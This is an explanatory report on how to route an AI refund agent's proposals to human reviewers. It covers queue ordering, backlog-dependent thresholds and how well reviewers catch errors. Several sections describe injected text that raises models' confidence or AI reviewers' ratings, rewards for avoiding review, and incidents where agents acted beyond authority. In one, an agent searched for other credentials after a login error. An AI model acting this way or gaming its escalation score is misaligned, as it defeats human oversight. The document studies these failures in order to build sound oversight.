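*First come, first served* is easy to explain and treats customers evenly, but the reviewer wouldn't reach the redirection until 12:13, too late to catch the van. Ordering by expected loss puts it second, at 12:09, which is also too late because the review takes 4 minutes. Of the three orderings, only ordering by deadline gets the redirection reviewed in time.

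Expected loss can justify escalating a proposal, but it often shouldn't determine which proposal is reviewed first. A parked refund can't cost the shop $60 while it waits, because no money has gone out. The only harm comes from the delay, such as a second complaint from the customer. Expected loss matters more for actions the agent has already taken, because the chance of undoing them shrinks with time. The shop should order parked proposals by deadline, or by how much harm another hour's wait would do. Ordering by deadline works less well when there is more work than time, because reviewers then spend their effort on proposals that are about to miss their deadlines anyway.

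Any fixed priority can also cause *starvation*, where some items wait indefinitely. If the shop marks 80% of its escalations as high priority and reviewers turn to the rest only when no high-priority ones are waiting, the other 20% may never be reviewed.

| Escalations per day | Average wait, high priority | Average wait, low priority |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 350 | 6 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |
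| 400 | 12 minutes | Keeps rising |

At 400 proposals a day, the high-priority queue still doesn't grow. It takes 40 of the 45 reviews available each hour, which leaves five for the ten low-priority proposals that arrive in the same hour, so half of those never get reviewed. The average wait for completed reviews would not show this, because it leaves out proposals still in the queue. The shop should also track the age of the oldest proposal waiting.

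The usual remedy is ageing, which raises an item's priority the longer it waits. The shop could also give every tenth review to the oldest item, whatever its priority. Audits need this protection most, because no customer is waiting for them and reviewers will put them off on busy days, when the agent may be seeing unusual complaints.

### Thresholds that respond to the backlog

If there are too many escalations, lowering the threshold can help, but reordering the queue can't. The earlier formula for the threshold included a delay cost *d*. When there is a backlog, *d* has to include the delay that each new proposal causes for others.

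Suppose an hour of waiting costs the shop $1.50 per customer, 15 proposals are waiting and new ones arrive at 37.5 an hour. The reviewers shorten the queue by 7.5 proposals an hour, so they clear it in two hours. An extra proposal makes the queue one longer until then, which adds two hours of waiting in total. Its own customer waits 20 minutes, and the 75 proposals that arrive behind it each wait 80 seconds longer. The added waiting costs $3, as much as the review itself.

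| Proposals waiting | Cost of the added waiting | Threshold, $60 refund | Threshold, $600 redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| 15 | $3 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 30 | $6 | 0.850 | 0.985 |

These figures leave out random variation and reviewers' mistakes, and they assume a constant arrival rate, although a lower threshold would reduce it. Still, the table shows that a backlog should move the threshold for minor errors much more than the threshold for serious ones.

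*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of people who check AI drafts. The risk threshold for checking a draft rises when the queue is congested, and falls when missed errors are more harmful or checks are more effective. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the system sets a maximum review rate and raises its permitted error rate until escalations fall within that limit. The statistical guarantee still holds, but at the higher error rate. Operators using this method should report the permitted error rate in force each hour as well as the one chosen at the start.

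### BACID

Content moderation has the same problem on a much larger scale. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a method designed for this setting, BACID (balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay).

When a post arrives, the AI keeps or removes it at once, based on the average harmfulness of posts of that type. It then decides whether to add the post to the review queue. A wrong decision does harm for as long as the post would have been of interest, which the paper calls its lifetime. BACID admits the post to the queue if

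β × expected loss per period × lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where β is a scaling factor. The right-hand side is a cheap stand-in for the cost of delay. Little's law justifies it, because the total time that posts spend waiting equals the sum of the queue lengths over all periods.

The rule also caps the length of each queue, because it stops admitting posts of a type once that type's queue is long enough. In one of the paper's simulations, posts of one type are usually harmless and those of the other are close to the borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the paper's standard value of β, at most two posts of the first type and six of the second can be waiting at once.

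BACID picks the next post for review using MaxWeight, an established scheduling rule. BACID multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, then takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

Lykouris and Weng give a small example in which sending every post to review is only a little better than sending none. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that time. Reviewing half the posts promptly would avoid half the possible loss. If every post is sent to review, the queue grows by half a post per period on average, until posts reach the reviewer after most of their harm is done. In a long run, at least two thirds of the loss remains. They also prove that BACID's shortfall against an idealized benchmark grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime, while the shortfall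 from sending every post or none grows in proportion to that lifetime. A hundredfold increase in lifetime therefore makes BACID's bound only ten times larger.

The simulation ran for 500,000 periods. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000, and there were always more posts than they could review. BACID's shortfall stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the current arrival rate and staffing but ignored the queue. This suggests that the actual backlog provides information that a staffing plan doesn't, though the simulation used artificial posts and gave BACID the true distribution of harm for each type.

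When the system has to learn those distributions from reviews, MaxWeight can leave a whole type of post unreviewed. In another simulation, text posts built up a long queue before the first videos appeared. The text queue stayed longer than the video queue, so reviewers never saw a video. With no reviews to learn from, the AI left every video up, although 95% of them were harmful. The paper adds a separate queue that holds one post whose type is still uncertain, and reviewers always take that post first. With this change, the AI soon learned to remove the videos.

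The shop could adapt BACID by charging, say, 30 cents for each similar proposal already waiting. A refund scored 0.90 has an expected loss of $6, so it would go to review if no more than 20 refunds were waiting. A refund scored 0.97 would be reviewed if no more than six were waiting, even though the basic cost rule would never escalate it. BACID has no fee per review because it treats reviewers as already at work. If the shop pays its reviewers by the hour, using their spare time costs nothing extra, so it makes sense to raise the threshold when the queue is empty.

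A more important difference is that a post is already up or down while it waits for review, as in the lane where the agent acts first and a person reviews later, but a parked refund hasn't gone out. If the shop used BACID's rule on parked refunds, it would also need to decide what happens to those not admitted to the queue.

### KL-PBD

BACID estimates the cost of delay from the length of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate it directly. In their model, a language model answers one question per round and gives a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends it to an expert. There is a cost for each wrong answer accepted, a cost for each question sent to an expert, and a holding cost for every round that a question spends in the queue. The best policy escalates when

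accuracy at this confidence level < 1 − marginal cost of deferral / error cost.

The marginal cost of deferral is the expert's fee plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one question to the queue. To calculate that increase, the system works backwards from the last round and compares future costs with and without the extra question at every possible queue length. The paper proves that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows, so the threshold never rises.

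The accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and selective feedback means that the system learns it only from escalated questions, after the expert has answered. The authors' algorithm, KL-PBD (PBD stands for pessimistic Bellman deferral), therefore uses a *lower confidence bound* in place of the measured accuracy. This is the lowest accuracy *q* that is still compatible with the reviews so far, by the test

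*n* × kl(measured accuracy, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*.

Here *n* is the number of completed reviews at that level, *T* is the total number of rounds, and kl (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are.

For 100,000 proposals, or 100 days at the shop, the right-hand side is about 14. If 20 reviews at some confidence level all find the refund correct, the bound is 0.50. It rises to 0.87 after 100 correct reviews and reaches 0.95 after 273. The bound is designed to rise slowly because once the system stops escalating at a given level, it gets no more evidence about that level and can't correct an estimate that was too high.

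#### Simulations

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Qwen models with three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an escalation, and 0.03 for each round a question waited. The queue held at most eight questions, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round.

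The table shows the average *regret* over 100 runs of 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two main models. Regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies, so a regret of 100 equals the loss from 100 wrong answers. KL-PBD+ is a less conservative version whose lower bounds rise faster.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
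| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Measured accuracy instead of a lower bound | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Score treated as calibrated, no learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Lower bound, but backlog ignored | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On MedMCQA, treating the score as calibrated gave 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, depending on the model, and 14 to 26 times that of KL-PBD. The score was almost useless there. When all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, but a rule that trusts the score treats them as certain. On NuminaMath, where the score was more informative, trusting it worked better than KL-PBD over this period. An operator with a well-tested score may therefore not need the more cautious rule.

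Ignoring the backlog was usually the most damaging mistake. It mattered little on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and seldom needed an expert. In a test on MedMCQA with even slower experts, the rules that ignored the backlog kept the queue full in 41 to 56% of rounds. When experts answered immediately, considering the backlog made no difference.

Using the measured accuracy without a safety margin was risky. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, that rule's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs. In the bad runs, a few lucky early answers had raised the measured accuracy enough to stop the reviews.

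#### What the model leaves out

In both papers, the experts are always right. If the shop's reviewers miss errors, their mistakes will also corrupt the learning, because every bad refund they approve makes the agent look more accurate than it is. Saketos and colleagues also assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant and that doubtful questions take no longer to review than easy ones, which is unlikely for disputed refunds.

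At the start of a deployment, KL-PBD has a lower bound of zero at every level, so it tries to escalate every proposal. When the queue is full, it has to accept the agent's answer. The shop's three reviewers can handle at most 360 proposals a day, so at least 640 would go out unreviewed on the first day, with no evidence that the agent was any good. For an agent that moves money, the shop should first review a batch of proposals without letting any others through.

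### Lowering the standard or making work wait

Lowering the threshold under load keeps the queue short but lets more errors through. Saketos and colleagues measure this effect in a separate simulation with artificial data, varying only the experts' speed.

| Chance that an expert finishes a review in each round | Average number waiting | Average threshold | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 77% |
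| 50% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.875 | 99% |

The queue holds less than one waiting question in every row, so a manager who looked only at the queue would miss the shortage of experts. The shortage lowers accuracy instead, most of the way to the 68% that the model achieves alone. Any operator who adopts such a threshold therefore has to keep auditing the system's output.

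The alternative is to leave the threshold alone and let proposals wait, which keeps the error rate the same but makes customers wait longer. The choice depends on how the cost of an error compares with the cost of the wait. Subtracting the $3 cost of a review from the expected loss, then dividing by $1.50 per hour, gives the hours of extra waiting that the review is worth, including the waiting it causes for other customers.

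| Proposal | Expected loss without review | Waiting worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $60 refund scored 0.94 | $3.60 | 24 minutes |
| $60 refund scored 0.80 | $12 | 6 hours |
| $600 redirection scored 0.98 | $12 | 6 hours |
| $600 redirection scored 0.90 | $60 | 38 hours |

Suppose the shop gets 400 escalations on a busy day and would finish with 40 unreviewed. If it instead sends out the 40 refunds closest to the threshold without review, and 6% of them are wrong, it loses $144 and saves $120 in reviews. The net loss of $24 is a small price for keeping 40 customers from waiting overnight. Doing the same with 40 redirections scored 0.98 would lose $480 and save only $120. The shop could also review all 40 by keeping its three reviewers for another 53 minutes, which costs $120 at their normal rate.

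A lower threshold therefore makes sense when errors are minor and reversible, especially if delay is very harmful. Waiting makes more sense when errors are serious or permanent, unless the action loses its value if delayed, as with the hold on a doubtful parcel.

Whether it is safe to lower the threshold also depends on why the backlog grew. If a sale brings in a third more customers with the same kinds of complaint, a refund scored 0.93 is as safe as it was the day before. But escalations may surge because a new product confuses the agent or because a group of fraudsters is submitting doubtful claims. A threshold that falls automatically would then release some of the proposals that caused the surge. Neither BACID nor KL-PBD would detect this quickly, since both assume that the risk of each type or confidence level stays the same.

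A reasonable compromise is to let the threshold move only for refunds and only within a fixed range, such as 0.95 down to 0.90. The thresholds for redirections and the rules that override the score would not change. If escalations rise as a share of all proposals, and not just in number, the refund threshold shouldn't move until someone finds out why. Once that threshold reaches the bottom of its range, the remaining proposals wait and the shop has to reduce the number of new ones.

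### Limiting what the agent takes on

Limiting reviewers' hours protects the reviewers but doesn't stop the queue from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this point about a proposed system for reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, where an institution might cap its examiners' combined review time at 100 hours a week. The backlog after each period is the old backlog plus the new work minus the cap, or zero if that is negative. The shop's 400 daily escalations need 26.7 hours of review, and its three reviewers supply 24, so the backlog grows by 2.7 hours a day. The paper concludes that the system must also regulate what enters the queue, with something like a congestion charge that rises until the incoming work fits within the cap.

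For an agent, the simplest limit is a maximum number of parked proposals, which Little's law helps to set. If the shop wants customers to wait no more than about 20 minutes and reviewers handle 45 proposals an hour, the limit is 15. When the queue reaches 15, the agent takes no new cases until it falls to about ten. The gap keeps the agent from stopping and restarting with every review.

Stopping the agent completely is wasteful, though. At 50 escalations an hour, it is handling about 167 refunds an hour, and it would have to slow to 150 for the reviewers to keep up. That would make 17 customers an hour wait, 12 of whom have refunds that need no review. It is better to pause only the kinds of case that usually end in escalation, if the shop can recognize them from the complaint. Otherwise the agent can keep working, leave the escalated refunds in the queue, and give each of those customers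 an honest estimate of the wait.

Slowing the whole agent makes more sense when it creates its own work. If the shop has it search last year's orders for refunds that were never paid, nobody is waiting for the results, so the agent can search when the reviewers have time. A limit is also useful when each case produces several proposals. The agent should finish its open cases before starting others, because a half-finished case keeps a customer waiting and its order record may change in the meantime.

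The shop can send fewer cases to review without delaying anyone by having the agent ask the customer for a missing detail, or by having a stronger model recheck borderline refunds. tianpan.co recommends both. It also recommends monitoring the queue as closely as the software, with alerts for its length, the time until a reviewer picks up a case, the time until a decision, and the share of customers who give up. The shop needs to track that share because the queue gets shorter when customers give up, which can make a failing queue look like it is recovering.

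## Errors that escape review

A wrong refund can reach the customer if its confidence score is above the threshold, so nobody reviews it, or if a reviewer approves it. Better reviewers can only reduce the second kind of error, and a stricter threshold achieves little if reviewers approve most of the proposals escalated to them.

### Wrong with high confidence

A language model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. *HACK* (2025) found that models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

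A second model may not catch such an error, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

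Suppose the refund agent and the model that judges its work both count a 30-day return period from delivery, but the shop counts it from purchase. Both will assign high confidence to a refund requested four days after the deadline. The judging model is more likely to catch the error if it has to find the rule in the shop's policy and compare the dates.

An agent can also get the facts right and misunderstand the goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's incident log. In the first, a user asked a coding agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. In the second, an agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. Those credentials might well have worked, but the agent had no authority to use them.

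A correctness score also doesn't measure intent, so reviewers can't use it to tell an honest mistake from an action the agent takes for reasons of its own.

A confidence threshold does little to catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model sorted 120 software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user could forbid a whole category. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person reduced this only to 11%, because just three of the 120 tools scored below the threshold of 0.6. Fixed rules for each type of action and random audits can catch confident errors because they don't depend on the score.

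### Text that raises the score

The customer writes part of the agent's input, and that text can change both the agent's decision and its confidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models that choose an action and give its probability without writing out any reasoning. In each of 1,440 simulated browser tasks, the model had to click the right button after a small calculation, such as comparing two numbers on the page. Each task came in three versions that differed only in an outsider's comment, which was harmless, gave a false answer, or gave a false reading of the numbers.

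Each cell shows the share of right actions, then the average confidence.

| Model | Harmless comment | False answer | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% / 93% | 37% / 83% | 37% / 76% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% / 95% | 80% / 86% | 27% / 80% |
| Luna Decisions | 79% / 77% | 34% / 79% | 45% / 55% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% / 90% | 43% / 89% | 40% / 79% |

With harmless comments, all four models were well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 2.6%. False comments raised the average error to about 36%. In 46% of the tasks that Jev 1.13 had got right, the false comments made it choose wrongly with a confidence of 0.8 or more. A higher confidence threshold didn't reliably remove these errors and sometimes raised the error rate among the actions that passed.

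False answers misled the models most on hard calculations, where the models seemed to accept the answer they were given. On easy calculations, false readings had the most effect because the models did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong numbers. A refund agent could likewise calculate correctly from a wrong price if a customer misstated the price of her kettle.

A little reasoning made the models much better at resisting false comments. On 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions resisted 39% of them, while GPT-6 Luna, which is built on the same base model, resisted 96% after writing fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. It took 1.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but that delay hardly matters for a refund. Instructions were less dependable. Telling the models to ignore outside information helped, but a refund agent can't ignore the complaint. Telling them to weigh outside information cautiously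 made false readings more effective on three of the four models.

A confidence threshold can miss manipulated answers even when their confidence is lower than usual. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted text into news articles to change the topic a model assigned to them, and used low confidence as an alarm. They set the threshold so that at most about 5% of untouched articles would trigger the alarm. On three systems, it missed 51 to 70% of the changed labels, although changed labels usually had lower confidence than the original ones (AUROC 0.80 to 0.91).

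The alarm failed because the models gave most untouched articles confidence scores close to 1. To leave 95% of those articles unflagged, the researchers had to set the threshold at only 0.62 to 0.70, so a changed label scored 0.80 passed even though its score was lower than most. When the inserted text was also designed to raise confidence, the alarm missed 99 to 100% of cases. The shop's threshold of 0.95 would have stopped the label scored 0.80, but only because the shop is willing to review 30% of its proposals.

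Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found smaller effects when they tried malicious text on Jev in 510 cases from an existing benchmark. The text shifted the probabilities but rarely changed the decision. Tuning it using the model's scores raised its success rate in new attempts only from 1.8% to 3.5%. It tended to succeed where the model had been nearly undecided or where the attacker controlled more of the input. An honest complaint about a cracked kettle is probably closer to these conditions than to Li and colleagues' tests, where every comment was written to defeat a specific calculation.

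A model that judges the agent's work is exposed to the same text. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) placed text in research papers to raise the ratings that AI reviewers gave them. The version that worked best on DeepSeek-Chat raised 96% of that model's ratings by at least two points. The same version raised none of GPT-5's ratings by that much, but a different one raised 34% of them by at least two points.

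Text can cause errors without being malicious. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context can make models give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they otherwise get right. Irrelevant context can also make them check their work less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took a model's nearly finished reasoning on mathematics problems and let the model continue for up to 64 more tokens. It stopped in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, compared with 21% without the text. An agent handling a long, rambling email thread may therefore recheck its answer less often.

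Small changes in wording, such as synonyms and typing errors, can also lower a model's stated confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used such changes to cut the average stated confidence of older models by up to 30%. In the shop, this would send more proposals to the review queue rather than let them bypass it.

The best protection is to base the score on facts the customer can't edit, such as the price in the order record and the courier's delivery scan. The shop should also include misleading complaints when it tests its threshold, since a score calibrated on ordinary complaints may fail on them.

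### Rewards for not asking

Reviews are expensive, so operators have a reason to discourage them. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent.

The cost rule shows the effect of penalizing escalation too heavily in training. If training adds a $3 penalty for each escalation to encourage independence, the best threshold for a $60 refund, from the agent's point of view, falls from 0.95 to 0.90. With a $15 penalty, it falls to 0.70. If training rewards completed refunds but doesn't penalize wrong ones, the agent never gains by escalating.

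The same pressure can make the confidence score unreliable. If the agent states its own confidence and is rewarded for avoiding review, it benefits from stating 0.96 for everything. The shop should reward the agent for how closely its stated confidence matches the outcome, as Hathidara's training does, and keep the number of escalations out of that reward.

People also respond to incentives. A manager whose target is 80% coverage can meet it by lowering the threshold, even if the error rate rises. GitLab's guidance on agents recommends treating a rise in requests for help as a sign that the system is not acting beyond its evidence, rather than as a failure. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that no reviewer will object unless they can do so without penalty. A quota of 100 refunds a day gives a reviewer a reason to approve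 them, and so does having to write an explanation only for rejections.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is well documented outside AI agents. An opinion article on the technology site HackerNoon cites a 2025 review of 35 studies in healthcare, finance and other fields. According to the article, the review's most consistent finding was that people agreed with incorrect AI recommendations.

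Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI agent. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code, which needed their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

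These figures come from a company explaining why it was making the automatic check its default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them, and people protecting their own money or data might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the bad commands were meant to be obvious.

The fall from 17% to 5% may have happened because the testers became tired, or because dozens of harmless requests had taught them to expect another. A break helps with tiredness but doesn't make errors more common, so the shop would need a different remedy for each. The study also didn't vary time pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews and surveys of software practitioners that oversight changes with time pressure, trust and risk, but this doesn't show how many errors a hurried reviewer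 misses.

Yan tested 113 people without software backgrounds on less obvious mistakes. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The study used three designs.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
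| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| Person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 67% |

People who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds each. The 67% is harder to interpret because it covers only the actions that people had to decide on under their own rules. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the moment when they were inclined to say yes.

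The middle row matters most for confidence-based escalation. The model had sent people all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so 70% of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, compared with 39% when people saw everything. People were no better at refusing the unrequested actions. Some may have thought the lounge pass was a good idea, a reason that wouldn't apply to a reviewer checking a wrong refund against a returns policy. Still, the result suggests that sending people fewer and more doubtful cases isn't enough by itself to make them review more carefully.

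### What an approval rate can't show

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to an earlier Anthropic article, and 97% according to a later one. However, they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more closely, but plans may also need changing more often than routine commands do.

Neither rate measures how good the reviews are. Suppose the shop's reviewers approve 97% of 300 refunds and reject the other nine. The approval rate would be the same whether those nine were the only wrong refunds or 45 were wrong and the reviewers caught only a fifth of them.

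A change in the approval rate is ambiguous. If approvals rise from 93% to 97%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading the proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

To tell these explanations apart, the shop needs the *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop. It can't calculate this from the reviewers' own decisions, because an error they missed looks the same as a correct approval.

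### Adding the two routes together

On a typical day, 53 of the shop's 300 escalated refunds are wrong. The table covers a slightly better day, with 45 errors among the escalated refunds and the usual seven among the 700 that nobody reviews. It compares reviewers who catch 90% of errors with reviewers who catch 60%, assuming that neither group rejects any correct refunds.

| | Catch 90% | Catch 60% |
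|---|---|---|
| Escalated errors caught | 40.5 | 27 |
| Escalated errors approved | 4.5 | 18 |
| Errors never escalated | 7 | 7 |
| Total wrong refunds paid | 11.5 | 25 |
| Loss | $690 | $1,500 |
| Reviewers' approval rate | 86.5% | 91% |

The weaker reviewers let more than twice as many wrong refunds through in total, but their approval rate is only 4.5 percentage points higher. A manager watching that rate could easily attribute the difference to the agent making better proposals that week.

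What the shop should fix depends on how many errors escape by each route. With these figures, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% removes more than half of the errors that escape. If the scores were overconfident and 70 of the unreviewed refunds were wrong instead of seven, the same improvement in reviewing would reduce the total only from 88 to 74.5, or by 15%, and correcting the score would help much more.

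The catch rate also determines whether reviewing is worthwhile. The 300 reviews cost $900 and can prevent at most 45 errors worth $2,700, so they pay for themselves only if reviewers catch at least a third of the errors. Reviewers who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would prevent only about $370 in losses. In that case, the shop would save money by sending everything out without review, and it would avoid false confidence that errors were being caught.

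### Making reviews work

**Reviewers need to see the exact change and where it came from to judge its effect.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

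For the kettle, the screen should show the $60 and the card it will go to, the price in the order record, any earlier refunds, the policy clause, and the customer's message and photograph. The agent's summary alone isn't enough, because it can repeat the mistake or leave out the detail that would expose it. Clear information doesn't guarantee a careful decision, though. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions with the amounts and recipients and still approved many actions that nobody had asked for.

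The review interface can hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has read the complaint and the order and decided what she would pay. If she writes $30 and the agent proposed $60, one of them has missed something. This targets automation bias, because she can't agree with an answer she hasn't seen.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's automatic check, which isn't shown the agent's explanations so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the tools' results made the check worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. People may react differently, and reviewing without seeing the agent's answer takes longer. If it adds 4 minutes per refund, doing it for one refund in ten adds two hours of work a day, which costs the shop $90. The shop can afford this as a regular test of whether reviewers independently agree with the agent.

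An operator can estimate how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones and recording whether anyone notices, as Anthropic's experiment did. The shop could add five deliberately wrong refunds to the queue each day, which would give it 50 results in ten working days for $150. If reviewers caught 45, the true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. If they caught 30, it would probably be between 45% and 74%, so 50 planted errors are enough to separate the two groups in the table.

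Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors can be used to estimate the number of real errors, which the approval rate can't. If reviewers reject 27 refunds a day and catch 60% of planted errors, about 45 refunds a day are wrong (27 / 0.6). This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. An obvious error, such as a $6,000 refund for a kettle, would inflate the catch rate, so the shop should copy past mistakes, including refunds on the wrong order and for slightly wrong amounts.

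The software must block payment of a planted refund even if someone approves it. Reviewers should know that errors are planted to measure the process, because a secret test used to punish people would teach them to reject anything unfamiliar. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but Anthropic's study doesn't test that.

The drop in detection from 17% to 5% is the best argument for limiting reviewers' load through shorter sessions, rotation and breaks. Each of the shop's reviewers handles about 100 refunds a day, so she passes 50 around midday. But limiting the load isn't enough on its own, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early missed it 83% of the time.

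**A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses.** If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. The second reviewer needs to see only the 273 refunds that the first approved. This costs $819 and prevents 10.8 more errors, worth $648 in total, so it loses money on $60 refunds. If each error cost $600, the same work would prevent $6,480 in losses.

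The real gain is usually smaller because reviewers overlook the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught six of those (5%), compared with nearly 14% of all the dangerous commands. Adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The HackerNoon article also objects that extra approvers each assume someone else has caught the problem.

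As a second reviewer, a model costs less than a person and doesn't get tired, but its catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. Anthropic's earlier test included 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and the automatic check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the shop, a second reviewer is most useful if it starts from different evidence than the first, such as the order record instead of the complaint.

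### Whether checkpoints become nominal at scale

The HackerNoon article argues that human approval was designed for rare decisions made with full information, such as a pilot overriding an autopilot, and becomes a formality when agents produce thousands of decisions. Fifty agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour generate 1,000 possible approvals an hour. Even if only a tenth go to people, the article says those 100 an hour would occupy more than three full-time staff. GitLab's guidance goes further and calls a checkpoint that nobody really exercises worse than none, because it creates confidence without scrutiny.

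*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that approving each action is already under strain. It cites warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity that users who see constant requests start approving them without scrutiny. To address this, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. The HackerNoon article similarly proposes weighting escalation by confidence. On this view, careless approval is a problem with reviewing every action, and selective review is meant to prevent it.

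The shop's figures support part of this reply. Of all 1,000 refunds, 52 are wrong, or about one in 19. Among the 300 that are escalated, one in seven is wrong. Reviewers who see only the escalated refunds check less than a third as many and find errors nearly three times as often, so they have more reason to keep looking.

But selective review only cuts the work by a proportion, so the work still grows with the number of proposals. If the shop grows to 10,000 refunds a day and keeps the same threshold, it will escalate 3,000 and need 30 reviewers. With its current three, it would have to raise coverage from 70% to 97%. On its current risk-coverage curve, even 90% coverage lets through three wrong refunds in every hundred. To avoid that without hiring, the shop would need a score that ranks refunds much better.

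Selective review also can't make people pay attention. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions in a short list made up mostly of such actions. The Business Times article suggests asking what risk each checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. The shop can answer this for refunds by measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If they still catch less than a third after the shop has improved the screen and reduced the load, the reviews cost more than the losses they prevent, and the shop would do better to spend the money on the score or on an automatic check.
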